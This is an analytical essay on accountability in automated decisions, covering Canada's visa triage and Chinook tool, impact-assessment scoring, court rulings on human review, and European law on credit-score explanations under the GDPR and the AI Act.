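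She has never been to Canada, so the software sends her file for a full review and groups it with others of similar complexity. The officer who gets it may work far from Nairobi, because IRCC moves files between offices. The officer opens the file in Chinook, which shows details such as her age and marital status in columns, and can open her documents alongside. The officer refuses her application using one of Chinook's ready-made reasons.

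| Stage | What the software does | What the officer settles | What she can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Approves her eligibility or sends her file for full review | Nothing yet | Usually nothing |
| Assignment | Groups her file with similar ones | Nothing yet | Usually nothing |
| Review | Condenses her details and shows any indicators | Which documents to read, and how much they count | File notes, if she requests them |
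| Decision | Offers ready-made reasons | Whether to refuse, and why | A letter with the legal ground and the factors |

One Reddit user quoted a refusal letter that included the sentence "I am not satisfied that you will leave Canada", a reference to the regulation, and a statement that the applicant's finances were insufficient. An applicant can learn the officer's conclusion from such a letter, but not how much money would have been enough or whether an earlier visa would have spared her the full review.

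Sorting can affect refusals even though the department is right that triage never refuses anyone. For example, officers might refuse 200 of 1,000 applications if they reviewed every one in full. If the software approves the eligibility of 500 people, including 5 whom a full review would have refused, the other 500 files contain the remaining 195 refusals. The refusal rate in the officers' queue is then 39%, nearly twice the 20% rate under full review. An officer who knows that the easy cases have gone may read each file with more suspicion. Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* raises a similar concern about officers who know an applicant's tier.

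IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of automatic approval as a reason for refusal. This is sensible, though it suggests officers can tell which files the software didn't approve. According to the department's impact assessment, officers don't know the system's rules or see its analysis. That should stop them from copying a score, but they can still draw conclusions from the queue a file is in.

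Now suppose a manager tightens the rules, and 100 of the 500 easy cases go to full review instead, including the 5 doubtful ones. Officers refuse those 5 people and sign the letters. The officers made the decisions, but under the previous month's rules all 5 would probably have received visas. (They may have deserved refusal. The example shows only that the manager's choice made the difference.)

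Something like this seems to have happened. In a binder for its incoming minister, IRCC (2025) reported that from summer 2024, in response to misuse of visitor visas, it had increased scrutiny and "adjusted its use of automation on certain visitor applicants". There may have been good reasons for the change, but a refused applicant would have had great difficulty finding out whether it had affected her, because the people who changed the rules don't sign the refusal letters.

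### How Canada scores automated systems

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets administrative policy for federal departments. Its 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them. The directive requires a department to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts such a system into use.

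The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce risk. Each answer earns points. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the risk questions carry up to 169 points, of which 55 concern data and 52 concern effects on people. A single question about the type of decision is worth up to 8. The mitigation questions carry up to 77 points, and a department that earns at least 80% of them gets 15% off its risk score. With $R$ risk points and $M$ mitigation points, the final percentage is

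$$
S = \begin{cases} 100 \times R/169 & \text{if } M < 61.6 \\ 100 \times 0.85R/169 & \text{if } M \geq 61.6 \end{cases}
$$

This percentage puts the system at one of four impact levels, which determine the department's duties. The main ones, as the Directive stood in 2024, were these:

| Level | Score | Expert review | Public notice | Final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
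| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | None | Software may make it | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | Software may make it | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | Notice and a description of the system | A human must make it | The department's most senior official |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | Notice and a description of the system | A human must make it | The Treasury Board |

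Departments must also publish a general explanation of common results at the lowest level, and at the highest levels they must explain each refusal to the person concerned. Staff training requirements increase with the level.

The discount for mitigation can change which rules apply to a system. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, the score drops to 45%, or Level II. The Directive then no longer requires a human to make the final decision or the department's most senior official to approve the system. The mitigation may have made the system safer, but the points come from the department's own answers. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so on a risk question, an unknown risk counts as a low one.

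The questionnaire could help people find out who is responsible, since it calls for the name of the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme. But a department can give vague answers. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) for a work permit tool list the respondent as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC" and the job title as "N/A".

### IRCC's assessment of visa triage

IRCC published its assessment of the triage system on 21 January 2022, according to the Open Government Portal. Three days later, IRCC (2022) announced that the system would cover all visitor-visa applications from abroad. The assessment put the system at Level II.

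At that level, the Directive would have allowed software to make the final decision. Canadian immigration law also permits automated systems to decide applications, and IRCC already uses them to approve some electronic travel authorisations without an officer. Officers therefore have the final say over visitor visas largely because of the department's own policy, which a later government could change.

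*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), the fullest analysis of the assessment, found that only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer. IRCC reported that it had processes for testing bias, keeping audit trails and logging overrides, but much of the supporting material isn't public. IRCC rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", reasoning that the system only sorts files and makes positive decisions. The assessment contains little about which facts the system uses or how it assigns applications to tiers.

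Experts at the National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the model and described its design. It is a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next. Refusals made up a small share of the past cases, which made training harder. If officers had refused 20 cases in 100, a model that approved everyone would be right 80% of the time but would miss every refusal. The developers therefore trained the model on only some of the approvals. The reviewers praised the method's clarity and suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

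This review dates from 2018, a year before the Directive, and doesn't cover everything in it, according to the page for IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022). The review also predates the model for the rest of the world, which IRCC introduced in 2022, and that year's updates to the models for China and India, so it is weak evidence about the system that now sorts applications from Nairobi.

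IRCC also sends a share of automatically approved applications for full human review. This is a good way to catch applications the software approved too easily. It is less useful for finding those the software failed to treat as routine, since they are already in the officers' queue.

Some other sorting tools have no published assessment. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists the assessment for study permit triage as "Not required", on the grounds that the tool doesn't make or recommend a decision. This seems inconsistent with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which puts systems that support decisions within the directive's scope. The same IRCC list shows the assessment of a spreadsheet aid, evidently Chinook, as "In progress", though the department had expected to finish it in autumn 2023.

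### What applicants work out on Reddit

Das and colleagues compared the assessment and the expert review with what applicants tell each other. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada, the oldest from June 2021. They used software to group the posts by meaning into 42 clusters, leaving out posts that fit none of them. The researchers checked the clusters by hand and found three that dealt specifically with visitor visas. They then closely read the roughly 160 posts in those three clusters, about 5% of the collection.

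One cluster was about refusals and how to strengthen an application. One user's friend applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours, declared C$1,500 for the stop and was refused for insufficient finances. The user asked, "Is this not enough?" Others in the cluster advised applicants to prove they owned property, attach an employer's letter confirming their leave, and avoid any hint that they might want to immigrate.

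The other two clusters covered delays and the timing of applications. People compared their own waits with the official processing time, which had risen from about 210 days to over 390. One had just received a result after 270 days. A pregnant woman asked whether to reapply for her parents before the birth or wait in case another refusal counted against them. An Afghan living in Kuwait asked whether to apply alone or with his family, and how large a bank balance to show.

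Das and colleagues describe three gaps, or "asymmetries", between the official documents and these discussions. The epistemic asymmetry is that the department can interpret its model while applicants have to guess at the criteria. The jurisdictional asymmetry is that the official documents present a uniform procedure, while applicants think their nationality, visa history or local visa office affects their treatment. The temporal-relational asymmetry is that the department classes the effects as moderate and reversible, while people miss weddings and job offers as they wait.

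The evidence is most convincing for the epistemic gap, which comes from secrecy rather than complexity. IRCC says that its if-then rules are easy for reviewers to follow and that it keeps them internal to prevent fraud. Preventing fraud is a fair reason to hide a required bank balance, since applicants could borrow the money for a month, but it isn't a reason to hide which official approved the rules.

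Applicants are also partly right about nationality. IRCC has separate models for China, India and all other countries, so an applicant's country affects which model sorts the file. The department says all three work in the same way, but they could still produce different results. Jagannathan reports in *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that no independent review has checked whether triage has uneven effects. A model that learns from past decisions could repeat old prejudices, and in 2022 a parliamentary committee found that racial bias was a factor in low approval rates for study permits among French-speaking Africans.

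Reddit users have to base their theories on a distorted sample. Suppose officers refuse 200 of 1,000 applicants, and one in ten refused applicants posts about it but only one in a hundred successful applicants does. Readers will see 20 refusals and 8 approvals, and may conclude that Canada refuses 71% of applicants instead of 20%. If several of the refused applicants mention balances of C$5,000, readers could easily believe in a threshold that doesn't exist. Das and colleagues worry that such beliefs could tempt people to misrepresent their finances, which would give officers more to verify and slow processing for everyone.

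The same distortion limits what researchers can learn from the posts. Das and colleagues don't treat them as representative opinion, and they note that deleted posts are missing. The posts also can't establish that triage caused anyone's delay or refusal, since applicants rarely mentioned algorithms and couldn't have known which tier they were in. People guessed at visa officers' criteria before 2018 too, and the study has no earlier period to compare with, so it can't show that automation made the process more opaque. It does show that the published assessment doesn't answer the questions applicants ask.

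IRCC told Jagannathan that its tools are mainly rules-based and that it publishes its assessments and entries in the federal AI Register. It also said that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. But Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, said applicants have no formal way to challenge a triage classification, and the records they can obtain contain no simple note showing whether triage played a part.

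### What the Federal Court has asked of Chinook

A refused applicant can ask Canada's Federal Court for judicial review, in which a judge checks whether the decision was fair and reasonable. If the applicant wins, a different officer usually reconsiders the application.

In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man challenged an Ankara officer's refusal to give him a work permit, arguing that AI had made the decision through Chinook. The judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which IRCC disputes, but held that the use of AI was "irrelevant" because an officer had made the decision. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools* quotes the ruling. The ruling settles who had formal authority but not how much Chinook influenced the officer.

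Later judges took the same approach but closely examined officers' reasons. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews the cases. In *Raja*, the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything. In *Safarian*, the court set aside a refusal because its reasons, largely stock phrases that appeared to come from Chinook, were illogical. In *Khosravi*, the judge warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

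The most detailed ruling is the Federal Court's *Mehrara* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, wanted to study management in Canada so that she could run a production business. Her son applied for a visa to go with her. The officer refused both applications, partly because the course didn't seem a logical step in Mehrara's career. Her study plan had explained why it was, but the officer hadn't addressed the explanation. The judge set both refusals aside.

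Mehrara's lawyers also wanted to know what Chinook had contributed. Its working notes and spreadsheets were missing from the court record because IRCC deletes Chinook material every day. The judge held that the court didn't need them in this case because the notes were temporary reminders, everything else in the spreadsheet was also in the main system, and the file contained no risk indicators. The officer testified that she didn't know what the indicators were. The judge found no sign that Chinook had restricted her discretion, but he cautioned that the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", especially for files that do contain indicators.

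Deciding the case on the reasons made sense because Mehrara could win without proving anything about software. This approach works less well when an officer reads only the spreadsheet but writes plausible reasons. The applicant then has to show that the tool affected the decision, but the material that might show this no longer exists. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that judicial review is a poor way to learn about government technology and suggests access-to-information requests and new legislation instead.

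The time officers spend on each file would be better evidence of their effective authority. The judge gave little weight to an estimate from Mehrara's side because it rested on untested assumptions. Her lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, has since told Jagannathan that internal figures suggest officers spend less than two minutes on each application. That average may understate the time spent on some files, because it may include others that triage has already partly approved. If half the files take 30 seconds and the overall average is two minutes, the other half take an average of three and a half minutes, which is still very little time to read a study plan, bank statements and an employer's letter.

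Officers remain the decision-makers in the sense that they sign the decisions and probably could have approved most of the applications they refused. The claim is less accurate for the whole process, because officers don't choose who gets the full review. The court cases about Chinook don't deal with that choice.

### British safeguards for decisions without a human

British law now gives people specific rights over some automated decisions, but they depend on how much a human was involved. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, have replaced an older and broader restriction. (The European Union's own Article 22 is important in the case of drivers whom Uber's software removed.)

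Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if no human had a meaningful part in it. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The safeguards in Article 22C let a person get information about a significant automated decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers make further rules, and FSP's *UK data protection reform and maintaining adequacy* notes that these could cover what counts as meaningful human involvement.

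If a British visa office copied Canada's process, a refusal by an officer who had properly reviewed the file would fall outside Article 22C. This makes some sense because the applicant has already had the human attention that the article would otherwise provide, but that is only one of its four safeguards. Another is information about the decision. An applicant refused by software alone would have a specific right to it, but one refused by an officer who leaned heavily on a risk score might not.

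An applicant who suspects that the officer merely approved the software's output needs to know what the officer saw and for how long. But her right to information under Article 22C applies only if the human involvement wasn't meaningful, which is what she is trying to find out. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' parliamentary report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) found that people often don't know that AI is affecting them at all.

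### Huq's argument from the duty to inquire

An older rule of English law, from the 1970s grammar school case *Tameside*, may fill part of the gap. Huq (2026) builds on it in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, arguing that officials who rely on an AI system should have to find out whether it is suitable and reliable.

A newly elected council in Tameside decided to keep its selective schools. The education secretary doubted that it could choose the pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. He ordered the council to return to an earlier plan to abolish selection. The courts found his order unlawful. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the threat, but he hadn't found out whether the council could manage reasonably well without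 the teachers.

Huq applies reasoning about schools to software, which is a fairly small step. An official who relies on a recommendation needs information about its reliability to make a rational decision. How much checking the law requires should depend on the legal context and on how heavily the official relies on the system.

When overstaying is rare, most of a tool's flags can be wrong even if it catches most overstayers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 visa applicants would overstay, and a tool flags 16 of them along with 98 (10%) of the other 980. Only 14% of the 114 flagged applicants would overstay. An official who knows this will treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, but one who knows only that the tool "catches 80% of overstayers" may treat it as near proof. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) discusses the danger that people will let an automated cue replace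 their own search for information.

The inquiry doesn't have to take much work, either. The officials in charge of Robodebt needed only to read their own agency's 2014 analysis of income averaging.

The main obstacle is that courts give authorities wide discretion. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court held that the authority mainly decides what to investigate, and that judges should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the present standard is adequate, because information about a system matters more as authorities rely on the system more. Huq cites *Balajigari* (2019), in which the Court of Appeal held that wide discretion makes it more important to have the relevant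 information.

Huq may be too hopeful here. An authority with no evidence of its tool's accuracy would struggle to defend itself, but one with a single favourable review probably could, even if the review were old. IRCC's 2018 review would be a good test. A British court might well find it irrational to rely on a review of earlier models, but it could also accept that routine monitoring since then was enough. The cases Huq relies on didn't involve software, so it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

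The argument works best when an official sees a score and gives it weight. A Canadian officer never sees the triage system's analysis, so it is hard to say that the officer relied on it. Nor could the officer investigate rules that the department keeps from its own staff. The duty would have to fall on the department, which is better placed to test a model once than thousands of officers are to question it file by file. A claimant would then need to persuade a judge that the sorting materially influenced the refusal, even though the officer reviewed the full file.

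If a claim did get that far, the court would want to know what the authority had checked and when, and what the software had produced in the claimant's case. *AI in local decision-making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, similarly tells English councils that an authority that can't explain its main inputs may struggle to defend the decision. Deleting the software's output every night would make that explanation harder to give.

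## Credit scores in Europe and the right to an explanation

A bank that refuses a loan often relies on a score that another company calculated. The bank may not know how that company calculated it, and the company can say that it didn't refuse anyone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, addressed this problem in 2023 and again in 2025. Both cases were about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

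Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. (For drivers whom Uber's software removed from its platform, a central issue was how much human review takes a decision outside Article 22.) Article 15 lets people see the personal data that an organisation holds about them. Where Article 22 applies, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

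### When a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. Its scores estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan by assuming they will behave like other people with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to OQ, the anonymous claimant in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong.

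SCHUFA gave OQ her score and described in broad terms how it calculates scores. It refused to say which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered this information a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

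Article 22 has three conditions: there must be a decision, based solely on automated processing, that has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. On the third condition, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low, and held that the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

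Calculating a score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes the same test as whether the scoring company's clients give the score a "determining role".

The CJEU wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation. The bank might have owed her one, but the court noted that a lender generally doesn't have the information needed to give it.

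The ruling also means that Article 22 forbids this kind of scoring unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated how businesses use scores but not how agencies produce them.

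The "draws strongly" test is about effective authority. In *Haghshenas*, the Canadian visa case, the judge held that the use of software was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. The CJEU instead asked how much the lender depended on someone else's output. A court might well find strong reliance at the hypothetical lender, where 98% of refusals stood after the officer's review, but it would first need to know how closely the officer had read the files.

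The test is awkward for the company that calculates the score, because the result depends on how the lender uses it. The same score could be a decision at a bank that refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off, but only a piece of information at a bank that reads the whole file. SCHUFA may not know which kind of bank is receiving the score. Refusal in "almost all cases" was enough for OQ, but it isn't clear whether refusal in 70% of cases would be.

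An American court is considering a similar question about job applications. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and that every employer rejected him. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday says that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Mobley argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because he had plausibly alleged that its software took part in deciding whom to reject instead of just applying the employers' criteria. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

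SCHUFA and Workday made much the same defence, but Workday has more to lose. The CJEU's ruling requires a company that shares in the decision to justify and explain its scoring, whereas a vendor in that position could be liable for discrimination if Mobley wins.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU had to decide what an explanation must contain. A mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, which had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

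The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". Oddly, the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not explained itself properly. The city authority responsible for enforcing that judgment declined to do so, saying that the agency had already told CK enough. The agency had told her nothing new since the judgment, and she went to court again.

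This time the court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought that the agency should give CK at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data earn the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the explanation was accurate.

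The CJEU held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court said that she must be able to understand which of her data the agency had used and how. A company must explain even a complicated calculation. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

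They also held that a company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. People need the explanation so that they can put their own point of view and contest the decision, and few could do either with a formula. Suppose the agency had sent CK this invented one for the probability that she would pay her bills:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.8\,-\,0.9x_1\,+\,0.4x_2\,-\,1.3x_3)}}$$

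If all three of her values are 1, the result is 50%. With $x_3 = 0$, it would be 79%. Even with the whole model, she might never work out that $x_3$ stands for a district where many people pay late. It would be much more useful to tell her, "We would have rated you as creditworthy if you had lived in a district with fewer late payers," and she might have strong views about being rated on that basis.

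However, a short explanation is also easier to fake. An expert acting for CK could use the formula to catch a false summary. The Vienna court had roughly this in mind when it worried that companies could supply incorrect information unnoticed. The CJEU answered that CK could ask for the profile the agency had actually produced for the phone company, and that the agency had to explain why that profile differed from the "equal weighting" result. This helps CK because the two results conflict. If the agency had invented an explanation that matched the refusal, she would have had little reason to question it.

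The agency's main defence was trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business's trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The company's interest can justify withholding some of the information, but the person should still receive something.

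This is a sensible compromise, because an official can check the formula even if CK never sees it. It is also slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the first Austrian judgment in CK's favour, and it only told the Vienna court how to interpret the law. The ruling doesn't address how the phone company chose the rating it required for a €10 contract.

### One refusal with three explanations

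An applicant may care a great deal about that choice if someone has recently changed it. Suppose the hypothetical lender's credit risk committee raises its cut-off from 600 to 620 in February. In March a woman applies for a loan and scores 612. The lender refuses her, though it would have accepted her in January.

The lender uses a simple points table, which works like this:

| Item | Her situation | Her points | Highest possible |
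|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | Same for everyone | 520 | 520 |
| Card balances | 65% of her credit limits | 10 | 45 |
| Time in current job | 7 months | 12 | 40 |
| Payment record over two years | One missed payment | 30 | 50 |
| Time as a customer | 9 years | 40 | 40 |
| Total | | 612 | 695 |

She would gain 15 points if her card balances were below 60% of her limits, and 10 points once she had been in her job for a year. Either change would take her past 620.

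The lender could explain the refusal in at least three ways, all of them accurate:

| Explanation | What she could do with it | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "High card balances and a short time in your job lowered your score." | Correct an error, or work on those two things | How much improvement would be enough, and that the cut-off had moved |
| "We would have accepted you if your card balances had been below 60% of your limits." | Pay down her cards and reapply | That the cut-off had moved, or that it might move again |
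| "Our credit risk committee raised the cut-off from 600 to 620 in February to reduce losses." | Question the change, or try a lender with a lower cut-off | Which facts held her score down |

The first explanation is a list of factors. The second is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the result, and it is very close to what the CJEU suggested. Neither mentions the committee. The lender accepts an applicant with personal data $x$ if

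$$s(x) \geq c$$

where $s(x)$ is her score and $c$ is the cut-off. The second explanation changes $x$ and keeps $c$ at 620. The third keeps her score at 612 and changes $c$, and any cut-off of 612 or below would have got her the loan. The refusal depended on both her finances and the committee's choice, but from the first two explanations she would think that it depended only on her finances.

If the cut-off had been 620 for ten years, the lender could have sent her the same first two letters. Nobody could tell from those letters whether the committee had just used its authority or the rule was older than her account.

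The omission can cost her money. Suppose she follows the advice in the second letter, uses her savings to pay down her cards, and reapplies in May with a score of 627. If the committee raised the cut-off again in April, to 630, the lender will refuse her again. The advice was correct in March, but she has spent her savings and may not understand why it didn't work.

The reason for the change also matters. The committee may have found that more borrowers with scores of 600 to 619 were defaulting, in which case other lenders may have noticed the same thing. But if the lender was short of money and wanted to make fewer loans, she is as good a risk as she was in January and should probably apply to another bank right away.

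An individual applicant has no say in a lender's policy, and the lender is entitled to become more cautious. If she could have only one of the three explanations, the second would probably help her most. But the third takes only a sentence or two to add, and it would also be useful to a consumer group that received complaints from several of the people who scored between 600 and 619. The group could ask the committee about the change instead of treating each refusal as a separate problem with someone's finances.

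The GDPR probably doesn't require the third explanation. If the lender refuses people automatically, "the procedure and principles actually applied" should include the cut-off of 620, because the refusal depends on it. It is much harder to read the phrase as covering the old cut-off, the committee or its reasons. When an outside agency such as SCHUFA calculates the score, part of the old gap remains, because the agency can explain why the applicant scored 612 but not why the lender required 620. The lender could explain that, but it might argue that Article 22 doesn't apply to its own decision because an officer reviewed her file.

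### How well explanation methods fit the legal standard

It takes some care to produce even the first two explanations correctly. A common way to rank factors uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the things that contributed to it. In a points table like the lender's, the contribution of factor $j$ to an applicant's score is

$$\phi_j = p_j - \bar{p}_j$$

where $p_j$ is the number of points she got for it and $\bar{p}_j$ is the average among the applicants the lender compares her with. Suppose the average applicant gets 25 points for card balances and 33 for time in a job. The woman who scored 612 is then 15 points below average on cards and 21 below on her job, so her job comes first in the list. If the lender compares her with the highest possible points instead, she is 35 points short on cards and 28 on her job, so her cards come first.

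Both lists are correct, but somebody at the lender or its software supplier chose the comparison, and that choice affects what she will try to fix. A truthful list of factors can therefore hide a second use of authority, though a much less important one than the committee's.

With more complicated models, the software usually has to estimate how much each factor contributed. Some methods build a simpler model that behaves similarly for applicants like her, and report that model's reasons. These estimates may be accurate enough for a developer looking for faults, but the legal standard is stricter, because the CJEU asked for the principles "actually applied". If the simpler model listed her job as the main factor when the real model had lowered her score mostly because of her card balances, the lender would be giving her a wrong explanation, even if the method worked well for most other applicants.

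Counterfactuals are easier to verify. The lender can change her card balances in the system and check whether the result changes, even if nobody understands the model. But there are usually several counterfactuals, and someone has to choose whether to tell her to pay down her cards or to wait five months. Some are useless, such as "if you had missed no payments", because she can't change the past. Others ignore side effects. If the model also counted savings, using them to pay off her cards might lower that part of her score.

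Of the two methods, counterfactuals seem closer to what the CJEU wants, but the court said only that a national court could find such an explanation sufficient, so one counterfactual may not always be enough. For example, if a lender told CK that she would have got her phone contract if she were ten years older, she would still reasonably want to know what else had counted.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that people often exaggerate how much the technical difficulty of explaining a model limits transparency. They say an institution can disclose useful information about even the most inscrutable model, such as the characteristics of its training data and its main design choices. They are right, but this information describes the system as a whole, so an applicant could read all of it and still not know why she scored 612. It would be more useful to a regulator or a researcher.

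### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for organisations that use AI systems in areas it treats as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to produce its output. A points table that staff wrote by hand would probably fall outside that definition, and so would Robodebt's averaging. The Act would cover a score that a machine-learning model worked out from past loans.

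The law has changed recently. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the EU published a set of amendments on 24 July 2026 and that they took effect three days later. That was less than a week before most of the rules on high-risk systems would have started to apply. The dates for credit scoring are now as follows, according to a marked-up text of the Act by another law firm, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

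| Provision | What it requires of a lender | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26(11) | Tell applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system to make decisions about them or help make them | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(2) | Give the job of overseeing the system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 27 | Assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it | 2 December 2027 |
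| Article 86 | On request, explain the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper, but probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

The amendments did not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the amendments did postpone the rules on which systems count as high-risk, along with Articles 26 and 27. The more natural reading is that applicants can't use the right until December 2027, though a lawyer could argue otherwise. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, also gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for high-risk systems that control access to essential services.

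Some lenders may escape the new duties for much longer. If a lender's system is already on the market or in use before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must bring their older systems into line by 2 August 2030, but private lenders have no such deadline. Raising a cut-off from 600 to 620 probably wouldn't count as a significant change in design, since the software would calculate scores as before. The committee could therefore refuse many more people without bringing an old system under the Act.

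Once it applies, Article 86 will fill part of the gap that the GDPR leaves. The GDPR's right to an explanation depends on the decision being solely automated, whereas Article 86 applies whenever the lender bases a significant decision on a high-risk system's output, even if an officer makes the final choice. The duty also falls on the lender, which knows its own cut-off. (The right is only a fallback, however, so it doesn't apply where other EU law already provides it, and the applicant must believe that the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.)

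To explain the system's role properly, the lender would have to tell the woman who scored 612 that it refuses nearly everyone below 620. It is less clear whether "the main elements of the decision" include the committee's vote in February. A court that read the phrase broadly might include the vote, because it made the difference between acceptance and refusal, while a narrower reading would cover only her score, the cut-off and the facts about her.

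Article 26(2) addresses authority more directly by requiring lenders to give overseers real power as well as training, which should prevent the worst kind of nominal review. But a lender could comply by letting an officer reverse individual refusals while leaving the cut-off to the committee. The provision also doesn't require the lender to tell applicants who the overseer is or what that person can change. Under Article 26(11), applicants learn only that the lender uses a high-risk system.

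The most useful records will go to regulators. A lender's assessment under Article 27 must describe its human oversight and what it would do if things went wrong, including its internal governance and complaints arrangements. The lender sends the results to the authority that supervises AI systems, not to applicants. The system's supplier must also keep technical documentation of what it designed the system to optimise, its main design choices and the reasons for them. Osborne Clarke's text also requires most organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, while banks keep theirs under financial services rules. If a Canadian visa office had to follow the six-month rule, and if Chinook counted as a high-risk AI system, the office would find it much harder to justify deleting the tool's spreadsheets every night.

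### Who benefits from secrecy

SCHUFA claimed trade secrecy and also argued that its clients made the decisions. Both claims may have been sincere, but together they left OQ with nobody to question. Cofone and Strandburg think claims of secrecy deserve suspicion because secrecy can protect the decision-maker as well as the system.

Like Aghion and Tirole, they describe the problem as one between a principal and an agent, but here the public is the principal, and institutions that make decisions about people are, to varying degrees, its agents. An agent may pursue its own interests at the principal's expense, and secrecy makes that harder to detect. One of their examples is the software Amazon developed to screen CVs, which systematically disadvantaged women. They claim that outsiders can't tell which secretive institutions are hiding something like this, not that all of them are.

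The interests of lenders and borrowers can diverge over the cut-off even when nobody behaves badly. Suppose that, of the 60 people who scored between 600 and 619, 10 would have defaulted and 50 would have repaid. If each default costs the lender €4,000 and each good loan earns it €500, the higher cut-off saves €40,000 and loses €25,000, a gain of €15,000. But 50 people who would have repaid are refused loans, and the lender's calculation includes only the €500 it would have earned from each of them, not what the loans were worth to them. An economist who counted the borrowers' losses might still consider the change reasonable, but the committee has no incentive to do that calculation.

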